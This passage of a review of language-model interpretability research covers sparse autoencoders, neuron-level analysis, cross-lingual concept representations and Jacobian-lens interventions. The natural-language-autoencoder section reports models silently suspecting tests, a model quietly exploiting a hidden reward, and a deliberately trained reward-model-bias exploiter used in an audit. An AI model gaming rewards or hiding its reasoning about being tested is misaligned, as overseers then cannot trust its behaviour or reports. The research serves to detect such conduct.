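Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B while holding some of their parts at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on a test of editing the model's knowledge. The result is weaker evidence against autoencoders than it seems, because one of the three random versions let each direction turn up to 37 degrees from its starting point, which leaves a lot of room for learning.

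### Are the dictionaries useful?

If a dictionary contains the model's own concepts, it should help with practical tasks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on probing. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline was on the front page, and trained probes on hidden states of Gemma-2-9B. Some probes used the hidden state directly, while others used only the 16 or 128 dictionary entries that differed most between the two classes. The dictionary probes should do better when labels are few or unreliable, because training them only requires selecting among existing concepts.

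To avoid choosing methods in hindsight, they simulated a practitioner who tries several on validation data and keeps the best. Adding dictionary probes to the options slightly lowered average accuracy under normal conditions, and brought no average improvement when there were as few as two training examples or when one class was rare. They compared dictionary probes directly with plain ones when the training data contained wrong labels, and on eight tasks where the test inputs differed from the training inputs. The plain probes did better on average.

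The failures can be partly explained. One task was to detect the phrase "living room", with test sentences in other languages. The dictionary had an entry for mentions of living rooms, but the probe also used less relevant entries, including one for scientific equipment. Keeping only the most relevant entry improved the result slightly.

This counts against the idea that sparse autoencoders give privileged access to what a model represents. It counts less against their main purpose, finding unknown concepts, because all 113 tasks came with labels. The weaknesses matter more for Tack and colleagues, who use dictionary entries as training targets, because a model that learns to predict an entry learns whatever that entry happens to track.

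### Describing a hidden state in words

The natural language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaces the dictionary with ordinary text. It consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study:

1. The verbalizer receives a hidden state in place of one token's embedding, within a prompt that asks for a description. It writes up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor reads the description, without seeing the original text or the hidden state, and outputs a vector.

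Training tries to bring this vector close to the original state $h$. For a description $z$, the loss and the reported score are

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(z)\rVert^2, \qquad \text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2},$$

where AR is the reconstructor and $\bar{h}$ is the average hidden state. FVE, the fraction of variance explained, is R² applied to whole vectors. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, in which descriptions that lead to better reconstructions earn a higher reward.

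This objective does not require the text to be true, or even readable. In early experiments, some runs began producing garbled text while reconstruction kept improving. The researchers therefore first train both models on descriptions written by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads a passage and imagines what a language model would be thinking at the end of it. This stage alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

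The team tested the descriptions on five kinds of question with known answers, for three Claude models. Scores rose during training, but sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, the score for descriptions of Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%, so most of the ability was there before reinforcement learning began. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French hardly reduced reconstruction quality. This suggests that the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words, not in a private code between the two models.

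The researchers also used the descriptions to look for thoughts that a model does not write down. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if the description of any sampled token referred to a test or benchmark. They flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, and more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 safety and capability evaluations. In seven of those ten evaluations, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate. Nobody can check the descriptions against what the model believed, but the rates changed in the expected direction.

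One experiment tested whether the model uses the information in a description of its hidden state. Researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but a line of code in its instructions rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the description to say that even numbers were penalised, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two vectors to the hidden state. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector. The edit didn't name a particular answer, so it probably changed information about the reward rather than just making a particular word more likely. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

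They also compared the method with sparse autoencoders in an audit, where an AI agent had to find out why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. The researchers had first trained this version on documents about an invented Oxford study, which described supposed biases in the system that scores its answers, and then trained it to exploit those biases. Sparse autoencoders found entries for single habits, such as adding chocolate, but not for the idea behind them. The method's descriptions in words sometimes named that idea, and occasionally the study itself. The method still rarely succeeded. The website Noqta put its success rate at 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with under 3% for other methods.

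### Invented descriptions

Many details in the descriptions are false. One description of a passage on Korean historical records named a chronicle that wasn't in the passage. In a check of the Opus 4.6 version, about 64% of claims about a text's theme were right, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about finer details. More training did not reduce the rate of false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for themes and trusting a claim more if it recurs at neighbouring tokens.

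The reconstruction score is a poor safeguard against false descriptions. In an outside test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, researchers started the training with deliberately false descriptions. The finished system reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal one, even though over 99% of its claims were wrong. The false descriptions still usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and their errors may have been consistent enough for the reconstructor to decode. Even the normal system got under 8% of its claims right by the end, so this small version may not be representative of Anthropic's.

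These checks cover only claims about the input text. The claims that matter for latent reasoning are about what the model is thinking, and these could be more or less reliable. For now, a description is best treated as a hypothesis to test by other means, as Anthropic did with the Russian replies when it searched the training data and found the faulty examples.

### Single neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that much of this machinery is unnecessary. A neuron here is one unit inside a layer's MLP. Neuron $i$ computes a single number $g_i$ and adds that multiple of a fixed vector $w_i$ to the residual stream:

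$$\text{MLP}(a_t) = \sum_i g_i(a_t)\, w_i .$$

Researchers had mostly stopped looking for concepts in individual neurons because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. A possible explanation is superposition, in which a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron.

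Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers, including himself, misread this evidence. He helped find the circuit that first illustrated superposition, in which an image model appeared to store a car among unrelated dog neurons. He now points out that nothing later in the network reads that combination back out. When he retrained the model with modern design improvements, at least 99% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. Smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as cars in general, and did not mix unrelated ones.

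Cammarata's preliminary estimate for language models comes from Qwen3-32B. He counts each neuron's positive and negative activity separately and finds that about 90% of these halves have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He thinks much of the apparent mixing arises because a neuron's job grows during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how much weak activity one ignores and what counts as one job.

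Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, published in November. Each layer of this model has many separate MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of neurons, which let a judge tell text that activates a neuron from random text 95% of the time. In a harder test, simulating a neuron's strong activity from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching it off. The first test was easier because random text is an easy comparison. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already reported, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoders.

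Two replies raise doubts about how far the results extend. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep at each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. Across 23 models, larger ones generally needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Goodfire's procedure keeps 7.8% of the active neurons, but that figure leaves out an expert that is always on. Including it raises the figure to about 18%. A full account of one prediction would therefore still involve a very large number of neurons, however clear each one is.

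In the other reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts the Goodfire team used. A description that predicts a neuron's activity on ordinary text might fail on gibberish, on attempts to bypass a model's safeguards or on patterns the model must learn from the prompt. Those are also the cases where one would most want to know what the model is doing.

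In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written in Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. They interpreted the fixed vector each neuron adds using the Jacobian lens, a linear map that shows which words a vector tends to make the model say. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Its vector also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented things related to the fact.

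Their leading example is a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active for both a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron promotes the word "John", as in John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. The neuron is therefore interpretable, but it represents a token rather than a concept, because the program and the evangelist share only a name.

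*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports that selected neurons, though not trained for the purpose, detect harmful text better than keyword searches but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model's behaviour with these neurons works about as well as using trained methods.

Hidden states would still contain superposition even if every neuron represented exactly one concept. The smallest GPT-2 has 36,864 neurons, and each adds its own vector to a residual stream of only 768 numbers, so those vectors cannot all be at right angles. Their contributions overlap, and someone who had only the hidden state would still have to separate them. Proposals to train on hidden states face this problem whether or not each neuron represents one concept.

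## Comparing the same meaning across languages and formats

The neuron that promotes "John" for both a password cracker and an evangelist responds to two meanings that share a word, whereas a representation of a concept should respond to one meaning expressed in different words. If a hidden state encodes the concept of a spider rather than the word "spider", it should stay much the same when the text says "araignée" or "the animal that spins webs". Researchers can test this by writing inputs that share a meaning and as little else as possible, then measuring how similar the hidden states are.

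Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, write the ideal as

$$f(t(x)) = f(x),$$

where $x$ is an input that expresses a concept, $t$ is any change that preserves the concept, such as a translation, and $f$ is the model's representation of it. A whole hidden state can't meet this standard, because the model also has to keep track of which language to write in. The realistic prediction is that some part of the state stays constant, or that inputs with the same meaning lie closer together than other inputs do.

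### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, is a method from neuroscience that tests the second version of this prediction. It compares the measured distances between hidden states with the distances one would expect if only meaning mattered. Here is an invented example with three items:

| Pair | Measured distance | Expected if only meaning matters | Expected if only language matters |
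|---|---|---|---|
| "spider" and "araignée" | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| "spider" and "dog" | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| "araignée" and "dog" | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

The usual score is Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each number with its rank in the column and correlates the ranks. The measured distances have ranks 1, 2 and 3. The "meaning" column has ranks 1, 2.5 and 2.5, because its last two entries tie, and its correlation with the measured distances is 0.87. The "language" column has ranks 2.5, 1 and 2.5, and its correlation with them is 0. These three states are therefore arranged by meaning.

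Each item appears in several pairs, so the distances are not independent and an ordinary significance test would overstate the evidence. A permutation test shuffles the meaning labels among the items many times and recalculates the score each time. With three items, the score can only be 0.87, 0 or −0.87, depending on which two items share a label. Random labels would match the real score a third of the time, so this example does not show that the score reflects meaning. With hundreds of items, random labels rarely produce a high score. But the test only addresses chance, and a high score could still arise because items with the same meaning also share a number or a distinctive word.

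### Eighteen concepts in six forms

In *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su (2026) used this method on 18 reasoning concepts, such as finding a greatest common divisor and modus ponens, the step from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q". They expressed each concept in six forms (English, Chinese and French prose, Python code, mathematical notation and a structured list of steps), with three examples per form, for a total of 324 texts. They ran the texts through five models with 1.6 to 8 billion parameters and saved the hidden state at the last token.

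The peak RSA score for concept was between 0.10 and 0.20, depending on the model, and shuffling the labels almost never produced a score as high. The score for form was between 0.43 and 0.53. Hidden states therefore group mainly by form, such as code, French or a formula, and meaning has a real but much smaller effect. Yuan and Su also trained classifiers to identify the concept from texts in one form and tested them on another. They were right between 33% and 60% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

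To find a small part of the state that holds the meaning, they then averaged each concept's states over all forms and found the ten directions along which the 18 averages differ most. Within these ten directions, the concept score rose to between 0.32 and 0.37, and the form score fell to 0.12 or less. Some of this change is automatic, because they used the concept labels to choose the directions. But in the three models for which they list results, directions chosen using half of the concepts still gave scores of 0.28 to 0.33 on the other half, which is better evidence of a common component.

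The evidence that the models use this component is much weaker. Yuan and Su copied the last-token state from a text in one form into a run on the same concept in another form, a technique called activation patching. They counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens stayed the same:

| Copied from and to | Tokens that stayed the same |
|---|---|
| English to mathematical notation | 65–73% |
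| English to Chinese | 27–50% |
| English to Python | 16–22% |

They conclude that models separate text that describes reasoning from text, such as code, that carries it out. But Chinese prose describes reasoning just as English prose does, and it did worse on their measure than mathematical notation. The measure may mostly reflect what kind of text tends to come next.

Copying only the ten concept directions left 90% to 96% of the top tokens unchanged, and the paper calls these directions "causally sufficient" for reasoning across forms. However, copying ten random directions left about 99% unchanged. An edit that does nothing would get a perfect score on this test, so a high score is weak evidence that the model uses the directions. The results also seem to contain a reporting error, since all five published averages lie outside their 95% confidence intervals. A more informative test would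 be to copy in the state for a different concept and see whether the output changes to match.

### The same word in several languages

Researchers have compared the same meaning across languages, starting with the question of whether models translate everything into English internally. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) studied Llama-2, whose training text was about 90% English. It used the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix $W$ to a hidden state from an earlier layer, as if that layer were the last. When Llama-2 had to translate the French "fleur" into Chinese, the middle layers gave the English word "flower" a higher probability than the Chinese word, which overtook it only near the last layer.

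Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers represent concepts, which lie closer to English words because the model was trained on so much English. They prefer this explanation to the more obvious one, that the model translates through English. They found that most of a middle-layer state points in directions that have little to do with any output word, which the logit lens cannot show.

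Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used patching in *Separating Tongue from Thought* to test whether a language model represents concepts separately from the language they are expressed in. They gave Llama-2 a prompt to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. At the last token of the French word, they replaced the hidden states with those from a prompt to translate "book" from German into Italian. The model then gave the Chinese word for "book". The copied states changed the concept, while the rest of the prompt still determined the output language.

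They then averaged the states for "book" over five prompts with different pairs of languages, and the probability of the correct Chinese word went up. If each language had its own representation of books, the model should not have been able to use this average. Averaging over different prompts in a single pair of languages did not raise the probability, so the gain does not come only from reducing noise. The results held in several other models. For simple nouns, this is good evidence that languages share a representation and that the model uses it.

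Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, repeated the experiment on 26 versions of EuroLLM-1.7B saved at different points in training. They used 256 pairs of nouns and took the averaged states only from languages not involved in the target translation. For most language pairs, patching in a concept produced the right word about as often as asking for the translation, or more often, even early in training. That counts against the premise that next-token prediction is slow to produce concepts, although the early part of a four-trillion-token run can still include a lot of text.

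Körner and colleagues read the outputs and found that some of the improvement from patching came from a change in which sense of a word the model chose. Asked to translate "avocat" from French, the model could answer "avocado", but with the averaged state it gave the expected "attorney", because an average over many languages loses the ambiguity of the French word. Patching also worked less well for rare words.

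In *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked for shared neurons instead of shared hidden states. For each of six languages, they identified the neurons in 20 models whose removal clearly changed the output, often fewer than 1% of the total. Switching off the neurons common to all six languages damaged the models in every language, while switching off as many random neurons had little effect. In newer models such as Qwen2.5, the common neurons mattered far more than those tied to particular languages. They take this as a sign of abstract thought, but it is weaker evidence than the patching results, because a neuron needed for every language might do something basic to processing any text, such as keeping hidden states at a workable scale.

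Languages also share a model's representations only partly. *Double Trouble* (2026) trained 40 models, each on English alone or on English and one of eight other languages. Adding a second language shifted the positions of English concepts more than changing the random initialization did, even after researchers aligned the models' representations. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) reports that whether distant languages share concepts depends heavily on the training data. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes grammatical mechanisms that 15 languages share, but they transfer best between languages of similar structure.

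### Function vectors and concept vectors

The translation experiments mostly concern nouns. Reasoning also needs relations, such as "is the opposite of", and here the results are less favourable.

An attention layer consists of many heads, each of which does its own lookup and adds its own vector to the residual stream. Suppose a prompt gives the examples "hot → cold" and "big → small" and ends with "clean →". To find the heads that produce "dirty", researchers take these steps:

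1. Record each head's average output on prompts of this kind.
2. Run prompts with the relation scrambled, such as "house → cold, eagle → small, clean →".
3. Insert one head's recorded output and measure how much the probability of "dirty" rises.
4. Add together the outputs of the heads with the largest effects.

The sum is called a function vector. Adding it to a prompt with no examples can make the model give opposites, so the vector might seem to be the model's concept of "opposite".

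Opiełka and colleagues found in 2025 that function vectors in two Llama 3.1 models change with the format of the question. For open-ended questions, the vectors for opposites were similar in English and French. For multiple-choice questions, the vectors for opposites and for categories ("table → furniture") resembled each other more than either resembled its open-ended version. The researchers used representational similarity analysis to find attention heads whose outputs group by relation regardless of format, and summed the outputs of the top three to form a "concept vector". These vectors had an average similarity of 0.8 between languages and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice questions.

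In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, their larger follow-up covering seven relations and four models, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) report that function vectors for the same relation are nearly at right angles across formats. The function-vector method and RSA also choose different heads, with at most one in common between their top ten lists in any model. A model has hundreds or thousands of heads, so the few with the highest RSA scores are bound to look consistent on the prompts used to choose them. The fairer test is whether the vectors work on new prompts.

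For that test, they mixed examples of opposites with examples of English-to-French translation and ended the prompt with "salty". Left alone, Llama 3.1 70B gave 49% to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which token gained most, in percentage points, when they added each vector:

| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
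| French, open-ended | "su", the start of a French word, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| English, multiple-choice | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

Unlike the concept vectors, the function vectors carried over the language or layout of the prompts they came from. But concept vectors usually had smaller effects, and they were almost useless when the prompt contained no examples of the relation. They seem able to strengthen a relation already present but not to introduce one. So the heads that have the largest effects depend on format, and the most general representation has less influence. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept heads might detect the relation and pass it on, or be only a backup.

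The 2025 experiments found no general representation for some relations. The best head scored 0.75 on RSA for verbal relations such as "opposite", but no head scored above 0.16 for "previous" and "next". The larger model still correctly answered 98% of questions about familiar lists, such as the days of the week, and 62% of questions about which item came before or after a marker. It may use a separate method for each kind of list. That would fit the drop in its accuracy on letter puzzles, from 35% with the normal alphabet to zero with a thoroughly shuffled one. RSA on head outputs could also have missed a representation with a more complicated shape.

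*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) offers some evidence that general representations help models. The researchers gave models a task with a hidden rule that occasionally changed. When models inferred the rule, their higher layers represented the context in an abstract form. Training that pushed the higher layers towards this form made such inference more common. This comes closer to an argument for training on hidden states than the translation work does, because the researchers changed the states through training and behaviour improved.

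### Similarity between models

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) compared 23 models from six families in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*. They recorded each model's hidden state for a word in a neutral sentence, "Thinking of the following concept: spider", and in sentences that emphasised, for example, the concept's sensory properties or the feelings it evokes. The difference between the two states shows how far and in which direction the context moved the concept.

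Context moved different concepts in different ways. In the four models analysed most closely, no single direction accounted for more than 15% of the variation among about 1,000 words. Abstract words moved in more varied directions than concrete ones, and words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less, although these correlations were modest, mostly between 0.2 and 0.4.

The pattern carried over from one model to another. To predict how "spider" moves in Llama, Hu and colleagues checked which other words move like "spider" in Qwen, then took a weighted average of how those words move in Llama. This predicted both the size and direction of the movement clearly better than when the averaging weights were shuffled. Models with higher scores on a general knowledge test also resembled the strongest model more closely.

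When different models show the same pattern, it is unlikely to be an accident of one architecture or random starting point. This agreement is only weak evidence that the pattern is a concept, because the models train on similar text with the same objective and would pick up the same superficial regularities. It is also no evidence that any of the models uses the pattern. Yuan and Su also report strong agreement between models on their ten directions, but they used the same 18 labels to choose the directions in every model, which accounts for some of the agreement.

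### Shared words and shared topics

Texts with the same meaning often share words, numbers or a topic, and any of these could make their hidden states similar. Yuan and Su's design is the most vulnerable to this. Their sample Python text for modus ponens defines a function called "modus_ponens", and they generate all six forms of an example from one specification, so an arithmetic problem probably contains the same numbers in each. Their 18 concepts also belong to just five domains, such as arithmetic and logic. A classifier that recognised only the domain and guessed the concept within it would be right 28% of the time (5/18), close to the 33% for GPT-2 XL, the weakest model. The other four models scored between 53% and 60%, so topic alone can't explain their results, but shared numbers and symbols might contribute.

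Hu and colleagues gave every model the same English words, so they used two comparisons to check whether word statistics explained the similarity between models. The models were more similar to each other than to static word vectors, and more similar in real contexts than when the researchers scrambled which words went with which context. Word statistics therefore do not account for all of the similarity.

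Topic is less of a problem for relations, because one prompt can mix words about temperature, size and cleanliness. But past-tense prompts contain only verbs, and category prompts repeat answers such as "fruit". A head that only tracked the kind of word could separate some of the seven relations in every format. Opposites and synonyms are harder to separate this way, since both can start from "big".

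The translation experiments rule out these explanations best. In the averaging test by Dumas and colleagues, one of the source languages was Chinese, so the average already included a state from the Chinese word for "book". Their test with a single German-to-Italian prompt used no state from the Chinese word, and the model still produced that word. When Körner and colleagues asked for Russian, none of the source languages used the Cyrillic alphabet, so the model could not have copied the spelling. Some of the wrong answers do seem to reflect only the topic, such as "arrow" for "archer" or "dress" for "skirt". But Körner and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected word exactly, and a state that carried only the topic would rarely produce an exact match.

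## Changing a concept inside the model and watching the answer

When Dumas and colleagues copied the hidden states for "book" into a prompt about lemons, they also copied whatever else those states contained. A more precise experiment would change only one concept in the state. If a model works out "spider" to reach the answer "eight", replacing "spider" with "ant" should make it answer "six". In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported many experiments of this kind on Claude models. These experiments are some of the best evidence for the second premise, that models compute intermediate results in their hidden states and use them.

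Besides patching in states from another run, researchers can edit a hidden state $h$ along a direction $v$ of length 1. Steering adds a multiple of the direction, $h + \alpha v$, and ablation removes the part of the state that lies along it, $h - (h \cdot v)\,v$. Strong steering can damage the computation and change the output for reasons unrelated to the concept. The evidence is more convincing when the output changes to the specific answer the researchers predicted, because damage alone is unlikely to produce that answer.

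### Deriving the Jacobian lens

Steering and ablation require a direction for each concept. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) obtain a direction for every token in the vocabulary, without labelled examples, by calculating how small changes to a hidden state affect the model's output.

Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. Adding a small vector $\delta$ to it changes the final-layer state at the same position or a later one, $t'$, by approximately

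$$\Delta h_{\text{final},t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta .$$

The matrix of derivatives, $D_{t,t'}$, is a Jacobian. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the change in the $i$-th number of the final state per unit of change in the $j$-th number of the earlier state. The matrix approximates the combined effect of all the layers in between, but only for small changes, because those layers are not linear.

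The Jacobian differs from text to text, so the researchers average it over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{prompts},\; t \le t'}{\text{average}}\; D_{t,t'} .$$

An invented example shows why they average. Suppose that strengthening one direction raises the scores of three words by these amounts:

| Context | "spider" | "eight" | "silk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question about the animal's name | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
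| A question about its legs | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| A question about its thread | 0.3 | 0 | 0.8 |
| A story that mentions it again later | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The direction mainly promotes "eight" in the question about legs, but over all four contexts it mainly promotes "spider", which is a better name for what it represents.

To read a hidden state, the researchers multiply it by $J_\ell$ and then apply the model's own final steps, a rescaling and the output matrix $W$:

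$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\, h)\big).$$

The result ranks tokens by how strongly the state makes the model output them, now or later, on average. The same calculation gives each token $w$ a direction, $v_w = J_\ell^\top u_w$, where $u_w$ is the token's row of $W$, adjusted for the fixed part of the rescaling. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains that a small step in this direction raises the token's average score fastest, because averaging the gradients gives the gradient of the average score.

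The logit lens, which Wendler and colleagues used on Llama-2, is the special case where $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) instead trains a separate linear map and a constant for each layer to match the model's final prediction. The tuned lens predicts the output better than the logit lens does, which makes it worse for finding intermediate steps. Gurnee and colleagues compared both with the Jacobian lens on a question with the unstated intermediate "Mars" and the answer "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network. The logit lens gave only meaningless fragments before the 58% point, then "Mars" and later "red". The Jacobian lens gave "color", "Mars" and "red" in turn.

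Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains how a trained map differs from a derivative in an invited review, *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). A trained map learns what usually follows from a state, including results that later layers have yet to compute. A derivative measures the effect of a change too small to trigger that later processing. Nanda also suggests why directions tied to output words should match a model's internal concepts. After reading "Michael Jordan", a model retrieves "basketball" before any question about his sport has appeared. Many circuits may need that fact, so it is efficient to store it in one consistent direction, and in some contexts the model uses it only to output the word.

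In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens gives readable results from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network, a range the researchers call the workspace. The results are mostly noise before this range and show the next token after it.

### Swapping "spider" for "ant"

The main intervention exchanges the amounts of two lens vectors in a hidden state. Take an invented state of three numbers, with (1, 0, 0) as the vector for "spider" and (0.6, 0.8, 0) as the vector for "ant". The two overlap, as vectors for similar animals might. The state (5.6, 0.8, 7) is then

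$$5\,(1,0,0) + 1\,(0.6,0.8,0) + (0,0,7),$$

so its coordinates are 5 for "spider" and 1 for "ant". Exchanging them gives

$$1\,(1,0,0) + 5\,(0.6,0.8,0) + (0,0,7) = (4, 4, 7).$$

The last number, which belongs to neither animal, stays at 7. For a matrix $V$ with the two vectors as its columns, the general rule is

$$c = V^{\dagger}h, \qquad h' = h + \alpha\,V(\sigma(c) - c),$$

where $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse, which finds the coordinates, $\sigma$ exchanges them, and $\alpha$ is normally 1. Doubling $\alpha$ makes twice the change, so the coordinates in the example become −3 and 9.

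Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When they swapped the model's internal representation of "spider" for that of "ant" at every token position, its top answer changed from "8" to "6".

Other swaps worked in less predictable settings. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model continued "Prepared to face the coming fight", and the lens showed "fight" before the second line began. Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the edit also affected the word before the rhyme. The researchers also asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small". Swapping the English "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long".

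They then tested 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the true intermediate. The swap made the predicted new answer the model's top answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with each of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps that used logit-lens or tuned-lens vectors succeeded substantially less often.

These swaps might work because the vector for "spider" already contains part of the vector for "eight". To check, the researchers also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which the two edits took effect. If swapping the intermediate concept worked only because its vector contained part of the answer, both edits should start working at the same depth. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth.

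Arithmetic shows the order of the steps more clearly. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens on Opus 4.5 ranked 21 first at about layer 71 on a scale of 0 to 100, then 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only near the end. The researchers also tested the order without the lens. They averaged hidden states from many sums that shared an intermediate value, then added the difference between two such averages to change that value. Changing the first intermediate value affected the answer at around layer 71, and changing the second did so at around layer 79, consistent with the lens results.

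Swaps in the same sum also show that later layers compute with these values. In Sonnet 4.5, replacing 42 with 63 made the model favour 70 (63 + 7), while replacing 21 with 63 made it favour 133 (63 × 2 + 7). The effect of 63 depended on which value it replaced, which is very hard to explain if the lens vectors only push the model towards outputting particular numbers. The lens also showed "doubled", and changing this to "tripled" gave 70 (21 × 3 + 7). Swapping the original 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition probably happens in parts of the state that the lens does not capture.

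### One concept, many questions

If a model has a general concept of France, different computations should all be able to use it. Gurnee and colleagues asked a model about France's capital, language and continent, among other things, and made the same swap from France to China each time. The answers changed to those for China.

They repeated this with countries, months, animals and number words, using four questions and twelve swaps per question in each category. The predicted answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and in 101 at double strength. The France example is unusually favourable, because at normal strength country swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials, while swaps in the other three categories succeeded in only 34 of 144. Number-word swaps never succeeded at that strength.

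Swaps failed mostly where the original concept was only weakly present along its lens vector. The model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or represent them in directions that do not match the number words. If the directions do not match, the failures reflect a limit of the lens and are not evidence against a general concept. Similarly, in the arithmetic tests, swaps worked on numbers the model had computed but had little effect on the 4 and 17 in the prompt.

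Some tasks did not depend on the lens vectors even when the concept was present. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped the "Spanish" lens vector for the "French" one. The model then identified the passage's language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still detect a French sentence inserted among the Spanish ones. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, so its appearance alone is weak evidence that the model is using the concept for a given task.

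In a test with line lengths, the lens missed a computation altogether. When the model continued a passage with lines of roughly equal width, it broke its own lines in about the right place, but no character counts appeared in the lens. Replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties did not change the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the count, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the count, the replacement changed the answer from F to S.

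The researchers conclude that the lens vectors matter for reports and flexible reasoning, but that routine processing can happen without them. They say they cannot predict whether a new task will depend on them. For the second premise, the line-length result means that a model can compute and use an intermediate value in a form that no lens vector represents.

### The small part of the state that changes the answer

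There are more lens vectors than numbers in a hidden state, so almost any state can be written as a combination of them. Gurnee and colleagues therefore count only the part of a state that they can reproduce by adding a few lens vectors, usually up to 25, with positive weights. The set of all such sums, which they call the J-space, typically accounts for less than 10% of the variance in a hidden state.

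To find out how much this part matters, they built a representation of each intermediate without the lens. For "China", for example, they averaged hidden states over prompts that implied China through different clues and asked different things about it, then subtracted the average for all intermediates. They split this probe into a sum of 25 lens vectors, which held roughly 10% to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. Then they repeated the swaps on 90 two-step questions:

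| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| The lens vectors for the two words | 60% |
| The lens part of the probe | 61% |
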